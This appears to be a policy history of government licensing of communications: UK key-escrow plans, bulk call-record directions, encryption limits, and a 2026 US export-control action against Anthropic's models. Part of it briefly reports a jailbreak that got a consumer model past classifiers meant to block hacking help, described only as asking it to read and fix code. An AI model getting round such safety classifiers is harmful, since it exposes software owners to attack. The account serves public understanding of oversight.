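The code behind both flaws was there because of the export rules. Companies that had kept this obsolete code for fifteen years were also at fault, as were programmers whose browsers accepted keys they should have refused. The flaws exposed American users too, although no law had ever limited the strength of encryption they could use. Browser makers fixed the flaws within months, and nobody has publicly linked a theft to either one.

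## Two British powers over communications companies

In March 1997, while American officials were using export licenses to promote key recovery, the British government proposed requiring a license for any organization that offered encryption services to the public. License holders would have to hand over their customers' keys when a minister signed a warrant. After two years of opposition, the plan had shrunk to a voluntary register, and the law providing for it lapsed in 2005 before any minister had used it. During the same years, ministers were secretly using an older telephone law to make companies supply records of calls and internet use in bulk. They did not admit this until November 2015.

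### The plan to license key-holders

A published encryption key is useful only if the sender can be sure whose it is. A trusted third party checks this and vouches for the key. It can also keep a spare copy of a customer's private key, so that a company can still open its files if an employee leaves without handing over the key. Ian Taylor, the science and technology minister, wanted a network of these organizations to support online trade. He published his plan in a Department of Trade and Industry consultation paper, *Licensing of Trusted Third Parties for the Provision of Encryption Services* (1997).

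The department presented the licenses largely as consumer protection. An applicant would have to show that it had competent staff, adequate insurance and a sound business plan, and that it could also meet the government's conditions for access to keys. To get a key, the police or an intelligence agency would ask a senior minister for a warrant. A central office would serve the warrant on the license holder, which would have to deliver the key within an hour and could not reveal whose key it was. The agency would pay for each request, and the license holder would pay for the equipment needed to deliver keys that quickly.

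People could still use any encryption they liked, and a company could run a service for its own staff without a license. But offering such a service to the British public without a license would be a crime, even if the provider charged nothing or operated from abroad. The department's definition of an encryption service included vouching for keys and time-stamping documents, neither of which hides a message. Under that definition, a volunteer group that vouched for strangers' PGP keys would probably have needed a license.

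Officials had considered a system similar to a general permit, in which companies could operate freely unless they broke published conditions. They rejected the idea because incompetent providers might damage trust in a new market. The government also planned to leave the license conditions out of the legislation so that ministers could set them later.

The plan's main weakness was that criminals could keep using encryption software that involved no license holder. The department partly conceded this when it wrote that the government might need another law to obtain keys that licensed organizations did not hold. Its best defense would have been the argument American officials made for export controls, that most people use whatever encryption comes with popular products. If licensed services became standard, the police could read most encrypted messages, though not those of careful criminals.

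Storing many customers' keys in one place also created a new target for thieves and dishonest employees. The department proposed that a license holder should compensate a customer for a leaked key without the customer having to prove fault. The government would reimburse the license holder if a tribunal later found that officials had leaked the key. The DTI's *Summary of Responses* counted 260 replies to the consultation, 45 percent for this kind of liability and 45 percent against. Many civil liberties organizations backed Akdeniz's reply in *First Report on UK Encryption Policy* (1997), which had letters to Philip Zimmermann about the use of PGP in Central Europe attached.

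### The retreat

Labour won a general election on May 1, 1997, while the consultation was still open. In April 1998 the new government announced in the DTI's *Secure Electronic Commerce Statement* that licensing would be voluntary. But a provider that wanted a license for a service that kept messages secret would still have had to make its customers' keys recoverable. The government was now offering official approval in return for access to keys, as the Clinton administration was offering easier exports.

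By 1999 ministers had dropped that condition too. According to Out-Law News (2005), they conceded that controls would be counterproductive. The first part of that year's draft *Electronic Communications Bill* provided for a register of approved providers, and the third part included a power to demand keys from people who held them. The government then moved the power to demand keys into a separate surveillance bill.

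Parliament passed the *Electronic Communications Act 2000* on May 25, 2000. Part I required the Secretary of State to keep the register, but only once a minister made an order bringing it into effect. Another section barred ministers from using the approvals to make anyone deposit a key with someone else. Part I would be repealed automatically if no minister made the order within five years, according to the expiry clause quoted by the Foundation for Information Policy Research, which had campaigned against key escrow. Industry had set up its own approval scheme, and ministers kept the register in reserve in case that scheme failed. They never made the order, and Part I expired on May 25, 2005.

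Out-Law News reported that the intelligence agencies had been nervous about the government's retreat and that the Home Office had kept the register as a "vestigial" power. That may be true, but the agencies had little to gain from the register because it could not be used to make anyone store keys. Ministers said they wanted a fallback in case industry regulated itself badly, which explains the clause at least as well.

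For the same reason, the expiry clause deserves only modest credit. Businesses and campaigners had defeated compulsory licensing by 1999, and the clause only removed the remaining power to set up a register. Without it, a later government could have started the register by order, though it would have needed a new law to add key escrow. The clause also differed from the one that ended English press licensing in 1695. Parliament had to vote to keep the press law in force, whereas a single ministerial order within five years would have made the register permanent.

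### Demanding keys from suspects

The government still wanted to read encrypted messages, and it pursued this aim through the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* (RIPA). Under section 49 the police or an intelligence agency can order a person to make encrypted material readable. They must have reasonable grounds to believe that the person has the key, that the order is necessary and proportionate, and that they cannot reasonably get the information another way. In most cases they need a judge's permission. The person can usually hand over the decrypted text and keep the key.

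This part of RIPA did not take effect until October 2007. ITPro's *Encryption law could mean jail time* reported that anyone who refused faced up to two years in prison, or five in an anti-terrorism investigation. People who have forgotten a password have reason to worry, though if a defendant produces enough evidence to raise doubt about whether he had the key, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he did.

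Section 49 can be harsher on an individual than the 1997 license plan, which threatened only providers with prosecution. But officials using it have to start with a particular person and particular material. Under the license plan, providers would have stored keys for all their customers, almost none of whom were suspected of anything.

France went further than Britain with licensing, but the outcome was similar. A 1996 law let people use strong encryption without individual authorization if a state-approved body held their keys and would hand them over on a lawful demand. The government did not issue the detailed rules until February 1998. In January 1999, Prime Minister Lionel Jospin announced that users would no longer have to go through a key-holder, and in March the government raised the key length allowed for unrestricted use from 40 bits to 128. In 2001, the French parliament made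 it a crime to refuse a judicial demand for a key to material that may have been used in an offense.

### Section 94 of the Telecommunications Act

Until the 1980s the British state owned nearly all of the country's telephone network, so ministers hardly needed a statute to get its operator's cooperation. The Thatcher government sold a majority of British Telecom in 1984. The *Telecommunications Act 1984* made it an offense to run a telephone system without authorization.

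Section 94 of the *Telecommunications Act 1984* let a Secretary of State direct an operator to do, or not do, a particular thing if this seemed "requisite or expedient" for national security or for relations with another government. The minister had to consult the operator first, but the operator then had to comply, whatever its other duties under the Act. Ministers were supposed to show each direction to Parliament unless they thought disclosure would harm national security, foreign relations or somebody's commercial interests. They could also forbid the company to mention the direction. The government could compensate operators for their losses. The Act did not require a judge to approve directions, and it set no end date for them or for the power itself.

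Section 94 applied to the telephone regulator, certain approved contractors, and public telecommunications operators (companies that held a particular type of license). The operators' duty to obey therefore came with the license, but ministers did not have to threaten to revoke it because disobeying was itself illegal. In 2003 Parliament abolished individual telecommunications licenses and let companies operate under general rules. It repealed the sections that defined a public operator by its license, but kept section 94 and applied it to all providers of public electronic communications networks. By then these included internet companies that had never been part of the privatization bargain. Parliament also tightened the test for directions, requiring them to be necessary and proportionate.

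### Call records in bulk

The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about the British intelligence agencies, published the fullest account of what ministers did with section 94. According to its judgment in *Privacy International and Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2016), GCHQ, the agency that intercepts communications, first obtained bulk records under a direction in 1998 and obtained them regularly from 2001. MI5, the domestic security service, began obtaining them in 2005. Companies sent regular feeds of data showing who had contacted whom, when, by what means and from where. The records could include the location of a mobile phone, and GCHQ's included internet use, but neither agency received the content of calls or messages this way.

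GCHQ mixed the records with data it had intercepted by other means, and about 5 percent of its original intelligence reports drew on the records. MI5 kept its copies in a database, generally for a year. The government called MI5's data anonymous because the feeds left out customers' names and account details, but an agency that has a phone number usually has other ways to find out who uses it. Both sides in the case agreed that most of the people in the records were unlikely to be of interest to the agencies.

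The government had good reason to want the data, because investigators could use it to find a suspect's unknown contacts, which they could not do with records the companies had already deleted. David Anderson, the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, concluded in August 2016 that the agencies had a proven operational case for the bulk powers. The tribunal's ruling and Anderson's review both also covered a second program, in which the agencies collected large sets of personal data such as passport and travel records.

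Despite the secrecy, this is not a clear case of drift. Parliament had given national security as a reason for the power, and the agencies used the data for national security. The tribunal also found that section 94 was meant to reach billing records, because in 1984 no other law could have compelled companies to supply them. But the first commercial mobile call in Britain was still months away, and the public could not get dial-up internet until 1992. The agencies might then have wanted an unlisted number or a list of one person's calls. Twenty years later, ministers relied on the same wording to obtain a continuous record of contacts and movements for a large part of the population.

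Privacy International, the campaign group that brought the case, argued that ministers had bypassed RIPA. That law set out how officials could obtain communications records, using notices that lasted only a month unless renewed. The tribunal replied that RIPA expressly preserved other powers, so the agencies had two lawful routes. This is a sound reading of the text, but it let the agencies choose the route with fewer limits. Members of Parliament who debated the new rules in 2000 did not know that route was in use.

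Few people were in a position to object, because customers did not know and the companies that received directions could not tell them. The companies also had less to lose than the providers in the 1997 plan, who would have had to build new systems and persuade customers to trust them with keys. MI5's feeds consisted of records that companies already kept for billing and fraud prevention.

Independent commissioners knew about the directions but checked only part of the system. In 2004 one of them, Sir Swinton Thomas, wrote to the Home Office that collecting and storing the records did not interfere with privacy unless somebody looked at them, a view the tribunal later rejected. Until 2015 the commissioner responsible for communications data reviewed how officials accessed the stored records, but not whether ministers should have issued the directions.

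### Admission, review and rulings

Privacy International sued in June 2015 over the agencies' other personal data and added section 94 to its claim in September. On November 4 the government published a draft of a new surveillance law and disclosed the bulk feeds. Privacy International says its lawsuit forced the disclosure. The suit added pressure, but ministers could hardly have asked Parliament to replace the power without revealing it.

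Sir Stanley Burnton, by then the commissioner for communications data, published his *Review of directions given under section 94 of the Telecommunications Act (1984)* (2016) on July 7. As the tribunal summarizes it, he was satisfied that ministers had issued all the directions for proper purposes, but he criticized the lack of written procedures and of a clear list of directions. He also criticized MI5 because the officials who approved access to the records were not independent enough. MI5 did not accept this criticism but agreed to change its procedure. A follow-up from his office (IOCCO), *Report of the Interception of Communications Commissioner*, records that the agencies began sending the office copies of the directions. The directions also began to state exactly which data a company had to supply.

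The tribunal ruled in October 2016 that the directions had been lawful under British statute, but that collecting the records had violated the right to privacy in the European Convention on Human Rights until November 2015. The public could not have foreseen the practice, because the government had passed up several chances to explain it to Parliament, and nobody had supervised it adequately. The tribunal thought the system met the Convention's standard once it had published rules and a properly staffed commissioner. It accepted the lack of an end date for directions, partly because the agencies reviewed them and limited how long they kept the data.

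The Court of Justice of the EU was stricter. The tribunal had referred the case to it in 2017, after finding that the bulk data was essential to national security and that the safeguards EU judges had required in an earlier case would put the country at risk. On October 6, 2020, the Court ruled that governments could not make companies carry out "general and indiscriminate transmission" of traffic and location data to security agencies, even to protect national security. The ruling was binding on Britain, which had left the EU that January, because it came during the transition period.

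When the case returned to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the government stopped defending section 94 under EU law. *Privacy International v SSFCA & Ors* (2021) records its concession that the law had no clear and precise rules, no time limit on directions and no binding review by a court or independent body. These gaps had been apparent in the text since 1984. The government still maintained that "bulk" collection is not necessarily "indiscriminate," and that the EU judges had not examined whether any particular data went beyond what a proper law would have allowed. The tribunal declared section 94 incompatible with EU law and left remedies for later.

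The ruling came too late to stop anything, because the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* had already repealed section 94, effective February 22, 2019. Under the new Act, an intelligence agency needs a warrant to collect communications records in bulk. A minister issues the warrant, a senior judge serving as a commissioner must approve it, and it lasts six months unless renewed. These rules add the time limit and independent review that section 94 lacked. Parliament kept bulk collection itself, this time after a public debate.

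The 2016 Act also let ministers give companies new kinds of secret orders, whether or not the companies hold a license. A judicial commissioner must approve these orders too. One kind, the technical capability notice, can require a company to keep the ability to remove encryption it has applied itself. In February 2025, after newspapers reported that Apple had received such a notice, the company stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new users in Britain. The reported notice would have gone further than the 1997 plan, which let companies sell encryption products without storing anyone's keys.

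### American cables and Indian internet licenses

The FCC licenses undersea cables that land in the United States, and a foreign buyer usually needs its consent to take over a company that owns one. When the Singaporean company ST Telemedia was buying control of the bankrupt cable operator Global Crossing in 2003, the FCC waited for the views of the Justice, Defense and Homeland Security departments. Their lawyers negotiated a security agreement with the companies that September, and the FCC approved the purchase on the condition that the companies comply with it.

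Global Crossing agreed to run its American network from a center inside the United States, to let officials inspect it at short notice, and to have screened staff handle surveillance requests without telling the foreign owners. Officials used similar terms for other foreign-owned operators. Under these agreements, the government still needed legal authority for each wiretap. Without such terms, a foreign-controlled company might have obstructed a lawful order or learned who was under investigation.

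Surveillance was close to the original purpose of the U.S. license, because the Cable Landing License Act of 1921 lists the security of the United States among the grounds for refusing or conditioning a license. Unlike section 94 directions, the agreements were also in the FCC's public files. But companies had little room to bargain while a purchase waited. Until a presidential order in 2020 allowed 120 days for a first review and 90 for a second, the departments had no fixed deadline and could hold up a sale by not answering.

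India limited encryption in the licenses it gave internet providers from the late 1990s. Customers needed the telecommunications authority's permission to use keys longer than 40 bits, and had to deposit the decryption key with it in two parts. Ian Goldberg had shown in January 1997 that a 40-bit key could be broken within hours.

Other Indian regulators wanted stronger protection. The central bank told banks to secure their websites with 128-bit encryption, so customers who banked online used keys more than three times as long as the 40 bits the internet license allowed. The 40-bit limit was so widely ignored that officials who wanted to act against a particular provider could easily have found a breach. The standard license introduced in 2013 dropped the limit and left customers' encryption to rules under the country's information technology law. It still banned providers from using bulk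 encryption equipment, which would have made traffic harder for the government to monitor.

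## Government permission for AI models in the United States and China

On June 2, 2026, President Trump set up a voluntary government review of the most capable AI models and wrote that he was not creating a license. Ten days later, his Commerce Secretary used export control law to require a license for two models that Anthropic had released that week. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Some American organizations regained access to one model after two weeks, and the public regained access to the other on July 1. China has required companies to register public chatbots since 2023, and its government announced from the start that it would control their political content.

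### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Such a model can help defenders repair programs or criminals break into them. The White House drafted an order on reviewing such models, but on May 21 Trump declined to sign it because, PBS reported, he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. The version he signed twelve days later cut the government's early look at a model from 90 days to 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

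In his order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump told the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models are "covered frontier models," based on a classified test of their hacking ability. A developer may ask whether its model counts. If it does, the developer may let the government examine it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners," and may choose those partners together with officials. Trump set no penalty for a developer that doesn't take part.

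Trump also wrote that nothing in this part of the order should "be construed to authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing" requirement. He denied only that the order created a licensing power, which is narrower than the explicit bar on mandatory licensing that Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* described. Another clause preserved whatever authority agencies already had by law, and the Commerce Department already had the power to require licenses for exports.

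### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model, on June 9. Mythos 5 had few safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who used it to defend software. Fable 5 was for the public and had classifiers, smaller AI programs that detect and block requests for help with hacking. A way of getting past such safeguards is called a jailbreak.

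Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, found a flaw. On June 11 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune (2026). *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reported that at least five other companies also contacted the administration that evening or the next morning. On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat it did not describe.

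The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times published Bloomberg's report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a license before giving either model to any country or "to any 'foreign person' wherever located." This covered citizens of allied countries, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restriction. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

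Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, confidentially tell one company that it now needs a license for something it could previously export without one. BIS does not have to publish a rule or ask for public comments first. A letter covering every foreigner was new. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department had fairly regularly sent such letters to makers of computer chips and chipmaking equipment selling to China, usually about particular buyers.

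The tool also bypasses checks that apply elsewhere in the export system. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review applications for export licenses, but Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that nobody had to consult them about this letter and that they had not reviewed it (S&P Global, 2026). Congress also exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, so Anthropic could not rely on the usual right to written notice and a chance to fix the problem.

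### Whether using a model is an export

Under the American deemed export rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. An employer may therefore need a license to let an engineer from abroad study restricted designs in a Texas laboratory, even if the designs never leave the building.

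An AI model consists of weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets during training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the weights the clearest fit for export controls, so Lutnick had a fairly strong case for applying those controls to foreign employees who could handle the weights. Ordinary customers never receive the weights. They send requests to Anthropic's computers, which process them and send back answers.

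Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why that exchange probably isn't a "release." BIS said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release if the person never learns the technology. It has also treated cloud computing, in which customers rent time on someone else's computers, as a service outside the export rules. The deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can use it to reconstruct something like the source code.

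The government's best reply is that a developer can copy a strong model through distillation, which means sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models this way. But if object code does not count as a release even though laborious reconstruction is possible, it is hard to see why a chatbot's answer should count as one.

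Rozenshtein describes another way the export rules might apply. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some cyberattack tools are on the control list. An answer that taught a foreigner to build one might therefore itself be an export. But Lutnick's letter covered all uses of both models, including help with homework and contracts. To justify that, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which was the point the two sides disagreed on.

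Lutnick cited a regulation on military intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, and a provision on temporary controls for emerging technology. He did not explain how the military intelligence regulation could cover a Canadian or a German. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Its sponsors evidently thought that existing law did not clearly cover them.

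On June 23 a customer, Legion Legaltech, sued over the letter. Commerce withdrew the restrictions a week later, so a court had little reason to decide whether they had been lawful.

### A serious flaw or a minor one

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and formerly the White House's chief AI official, gave the fullest version of the government's account the day after the letter. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the barrier between the consumer model and the hacking abilities of Mythos. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and acted "reluctantly" after he refused. A senior official told Politico, as quoted by IAPP, that the administration had turned to export controls only after "begging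 them for hours to work with us."

According to the White House, officials had already threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes a source close to Anthropic as saying that the company cut off this customer, a global telecommunications firm, without any such threat. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that suspicions of Chinese access were part of the reason for the June letter. Anthropic replied that nobody had mentioned these suspicions in the talks about the jailbreak.

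Anthropic's account of the flaw is very different. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a program and fix its flaws. It said the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, added test results. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do that too.

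Anthropic ran those tests itself, but it named the models, so other researchers could repeat them. If the results are right, the letter kept foreigners from a capability they could already get from a Chinese model. American officials faced the same problem in the late 1990s, when foreign companies sold encryption that American companies could not export. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report." The Decoder reported that more than 100 security experts and technology executives wrote to the government in Anthropic's defense.

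The evidence on how Anthropic behaved is more mixed. A Lawfare article criticized the company, saying it "blew them off" when officials raised Jassy's concerns. Accounts of what happened before Fable's release also differ. Anthropic says it had explicit government approval to deploy the model, a source close to the company told Axios only that officials had not objected, and an administration official said the government had asked for a delay. No public document settles this, though a formal license would have produced one.

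Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of organizations use Mythos 5 again. Without giving details, he said the company had promised to work with the government "on protocols and standards and releases," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the controls entirely. He wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5," according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

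The company's published commitments went well beyond the flaw. Anthropic promised officials early access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks and misuse, and computing power for government research. Some of this continued work it had done with the government for almost two years, so not all of it resulted from the letter. But Anthropic was in a weak position to bargain while its two most powerful models were off the market, even though it could still sell older ones, and it made promises about later models to get permission for those two. Software companies did much the same in 1996, when they promised key recovery in later products in return for permission to export products with 56-bit encryption.

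### The Pentagon and the supply-chain designation

Anthropic was already in court against another part of the same administration. In fall 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked the company to let the military use its Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that the models were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI made possible.

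The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel its services as essential to national security. At 3:47 p.m. on the day of the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its products. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and forbade any company doing business with the military to "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic."

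The Pentagon may choose its own software suppliers, but Hegseth's announcement went much further than a decision not to buy from Anthropic. The statute he used, which Congress passed in response to fears of sabotage by adversaries, lets a defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems, but not forbid a contractor to use the supplier's product in its own payroll office. Although a supply-chain designation is not a license, his order, taken literally, would have made Anthropic's access to a large part of American business depend on staying on good terms with the government.

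Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing and exceeded the statute. The government's entire written justification was a four-page memorandum dated March 2, three days after the announcements. The official who wrote it complained that Anthropic had been "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press" and warned that the company could disable its models during a military operation. The government later backed away from that warning, and nobody disputed that Anthropic has no access to a model once the military has installed it. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, the same official emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." Lin found the email hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage.

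The government won the other case, which Anthropic had brought in the federal appeals court in Washington to challenge its designation under a separate law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On September 25, two of the three judges ruled that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under that law or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in November that the majority had accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

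Differences between the two laws can partly explain why the courts reached opposite results. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reported that the government told the appeals court the designations were "distinct agency actions." But Anthropic argued in both courts that the designations punished its speech, and the judges seem to have differed mostly in how willing they were to question a national security explanation. When the appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April, it emphasized that the country was fighting a war and weighed that against "financial harm to a single private company."

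Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a group close to the administration, made the best public case for the Pentagon. He argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticize the government, but a supplier that the military depends on cannot keep control over lawful military uses. This argument justifies choosing another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon could do, but it does not justify banning contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

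### Evidence on whether the June letter was retaliation

Hegseth did the most to connect the two disputes. After Lutnick's letter, he wrote of Anthropic's removal from the Pentagon that "every passing day proves why that was the right move." Other officials also described their complaints in personal terms. One told Axios that people who had wanted to give the company another chance felt betrayed, and that Anthropic had "screwed us." A source familiar with the administration's thinking said the solution might be a change of attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy." Officials also resented that the company had enlisted a security expert they considered a "radical Democrat," although it did so after the models had gone offline.

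The letter applied to only one company, though in Anthropic's tests other companies' models could also do what had alarmed officials. An administration official responded that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. That response is consistent if officials were concerned about Mythos's full abilities, but Amazon's researchers had not reached those.

Several facts weigh against a link between the controls and the Pentagon dispute. The warning came from an investor that stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered, and Jassy told Bessent he was worried about every leading laboratory's models. The White House had led an effort to repair relations after the dispute, and several agencies had begun working with Mythos in April. Lutnick lifted the controls within three weeks, once Anthropic had a fix. Sacks and a White House official both denied any link to the dispute. Kessler testified that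 the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risk, which he attributed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office. Anthropic later wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The evidence that the June letter was retaliation is much weaker than in the Pentagon dispute. Lin had documented evidence linking Anthropic's public criticism to a penalty, while the June letter came at most two days after a technical report. Alarm and bad temper explain most of what officials did. Past hostility may have made them quicker to use the harshest measure, but no court has ruled on their motive and no internal document about it has come out. Secrecy helped the government act fast, but the government now can't clear itself because Lutnick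 never gave a reason that anyone could check against the evidence.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

De facto licensing is a system that officials call voluntary but that in practice requires companies to get the government's consent. A person familiar with the June events used almost those words to Axios, adding, "Companies will not screw with the White House." An administration official said that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration.

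OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on June 26, while Fable was still offline, it released the model only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling this "bad news." OpenAI said it had shared the partners' names with the government, while Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* called them "government-approved." On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

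OpenAI lost about twelve days by agreeing to the officials' request. The request weakens the theory that officials were targeting only Anthropic, but it strengthens the case that a license existed in practice. Officials issued no order that OpenAI could appeal and published no finding about the model. The company may have agreed partly because it shared the concern about hacking, but it also knew what had happened two weeks earlier to a company that refused.

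When a member of Congress asked Kessler in July how the government could get the next laboratory to come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models." Radio officials had given station owners similar hints in 1933 and 2025.

The framework that Trump ordered on June 2 was due within 60 days. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, listed the gaps in October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Outsiders did not know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether a participating company may also share its model with foreign governments. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

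There are reasons to keep the test of hacking ability secret. Publishing it would help developers train models to score just below the threshold, and could point attackers to useful skills. Those reasons don't apply to the deadlines, the rules for choosing trusted partners or the grounds for delaying a release, and BIS publishes rules of that kind for most other exports.

Conner's organization, a liberal think tank that opposes Trump, imagines an administration giving early access to one party's committee and withholding it from the other's. It offers no evidence that this has happened, and it concedes that another administration might legitimately have restricted Mythos, but it argues that outsiders could not tell a legitimate restriction from a political one. Anthropic had already endorsed giving the government power to block dangerous models. Days before the letter, Amodei had called for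 such a power, with outside testing and protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions," so the company's complaint was about how the government used the power.

### The September accord

On September 29 Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. In an executive order issued the same day, Trump told federal agencies to use the term, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in "What's In A Name?" (November 2026).

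Reuters reported on December 3, in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor," that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

These commitments concern how a company manages itself, so officials would have fewer occasions to judge a particular model or the political views of the people who built it. An outside auditor can also find problems that a government test of hacking ability would miss. But failing an audit could have consequences even without a license requirement, if BIS can send another letter. The accord also suits companies that can pay for safety teams and auditors. A small developer outside it faces no formal barrier, though customers and officials may come to expect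 the same arrangements from everyone.

### Registering a chatbot in China

American officials have presented their review of new models as a matter of hacking and national security, and there is no public evidence that they have made a release depend on what a model says about politics. However, as the Center for American Progress points out, Trump issued an executive order against "woke AI" that requires the models federal agencies buy to be ideologically neutral. China has published rules on political content that a chatbot must meet before it can be offered to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023, which took effect that August. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent output that incites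 people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity, as well as terrorist propaganda, pornography and ethnic hatred.

Article 17 applies to any service able to shape public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice takes in nearly every chatbot open to the public. The provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the regulator. The process works roughly as follows:

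1. The company tests its training data and its model's answers against a national standard, or pays someone else to do so.
2. It submits the results to the provincial office of the regulator, with descriptions of the model, its data and its methods for filtering content.
3. Provincial officials review the papers and put their own questions to the model.
4. They pass the application to the national office, which decides whether to add the service to its public list.

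Chinese law treats government permission for an AI model as a filing, and under the older rules on algorithms a company files within ten working days after starting a service. In practice, though, the regulator has made companies wait for clearance before launching chatbots to the public. Baidu, the search company, unveiled its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until August 31, when the first group of companies got clearance. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. A company that builds an application on an already registered model can use a shorter local procedure.

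The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that Chinese officials questioned companies' models in batches, often about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one company said it failed its first attempt without a clear explanation, asked other companies for advice, and passed after a months-long process. The company evidently could not learn everything officials wanted from a published standard.

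Registration also supports surveillance. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers a user doing something illegal with its service must restrict or cut off the user's access, keep the records and report to the authorities. Chinese law makes some political speech illegal, so providers may have to report users for political conversations as well as for fraud.

### The Chinese tests

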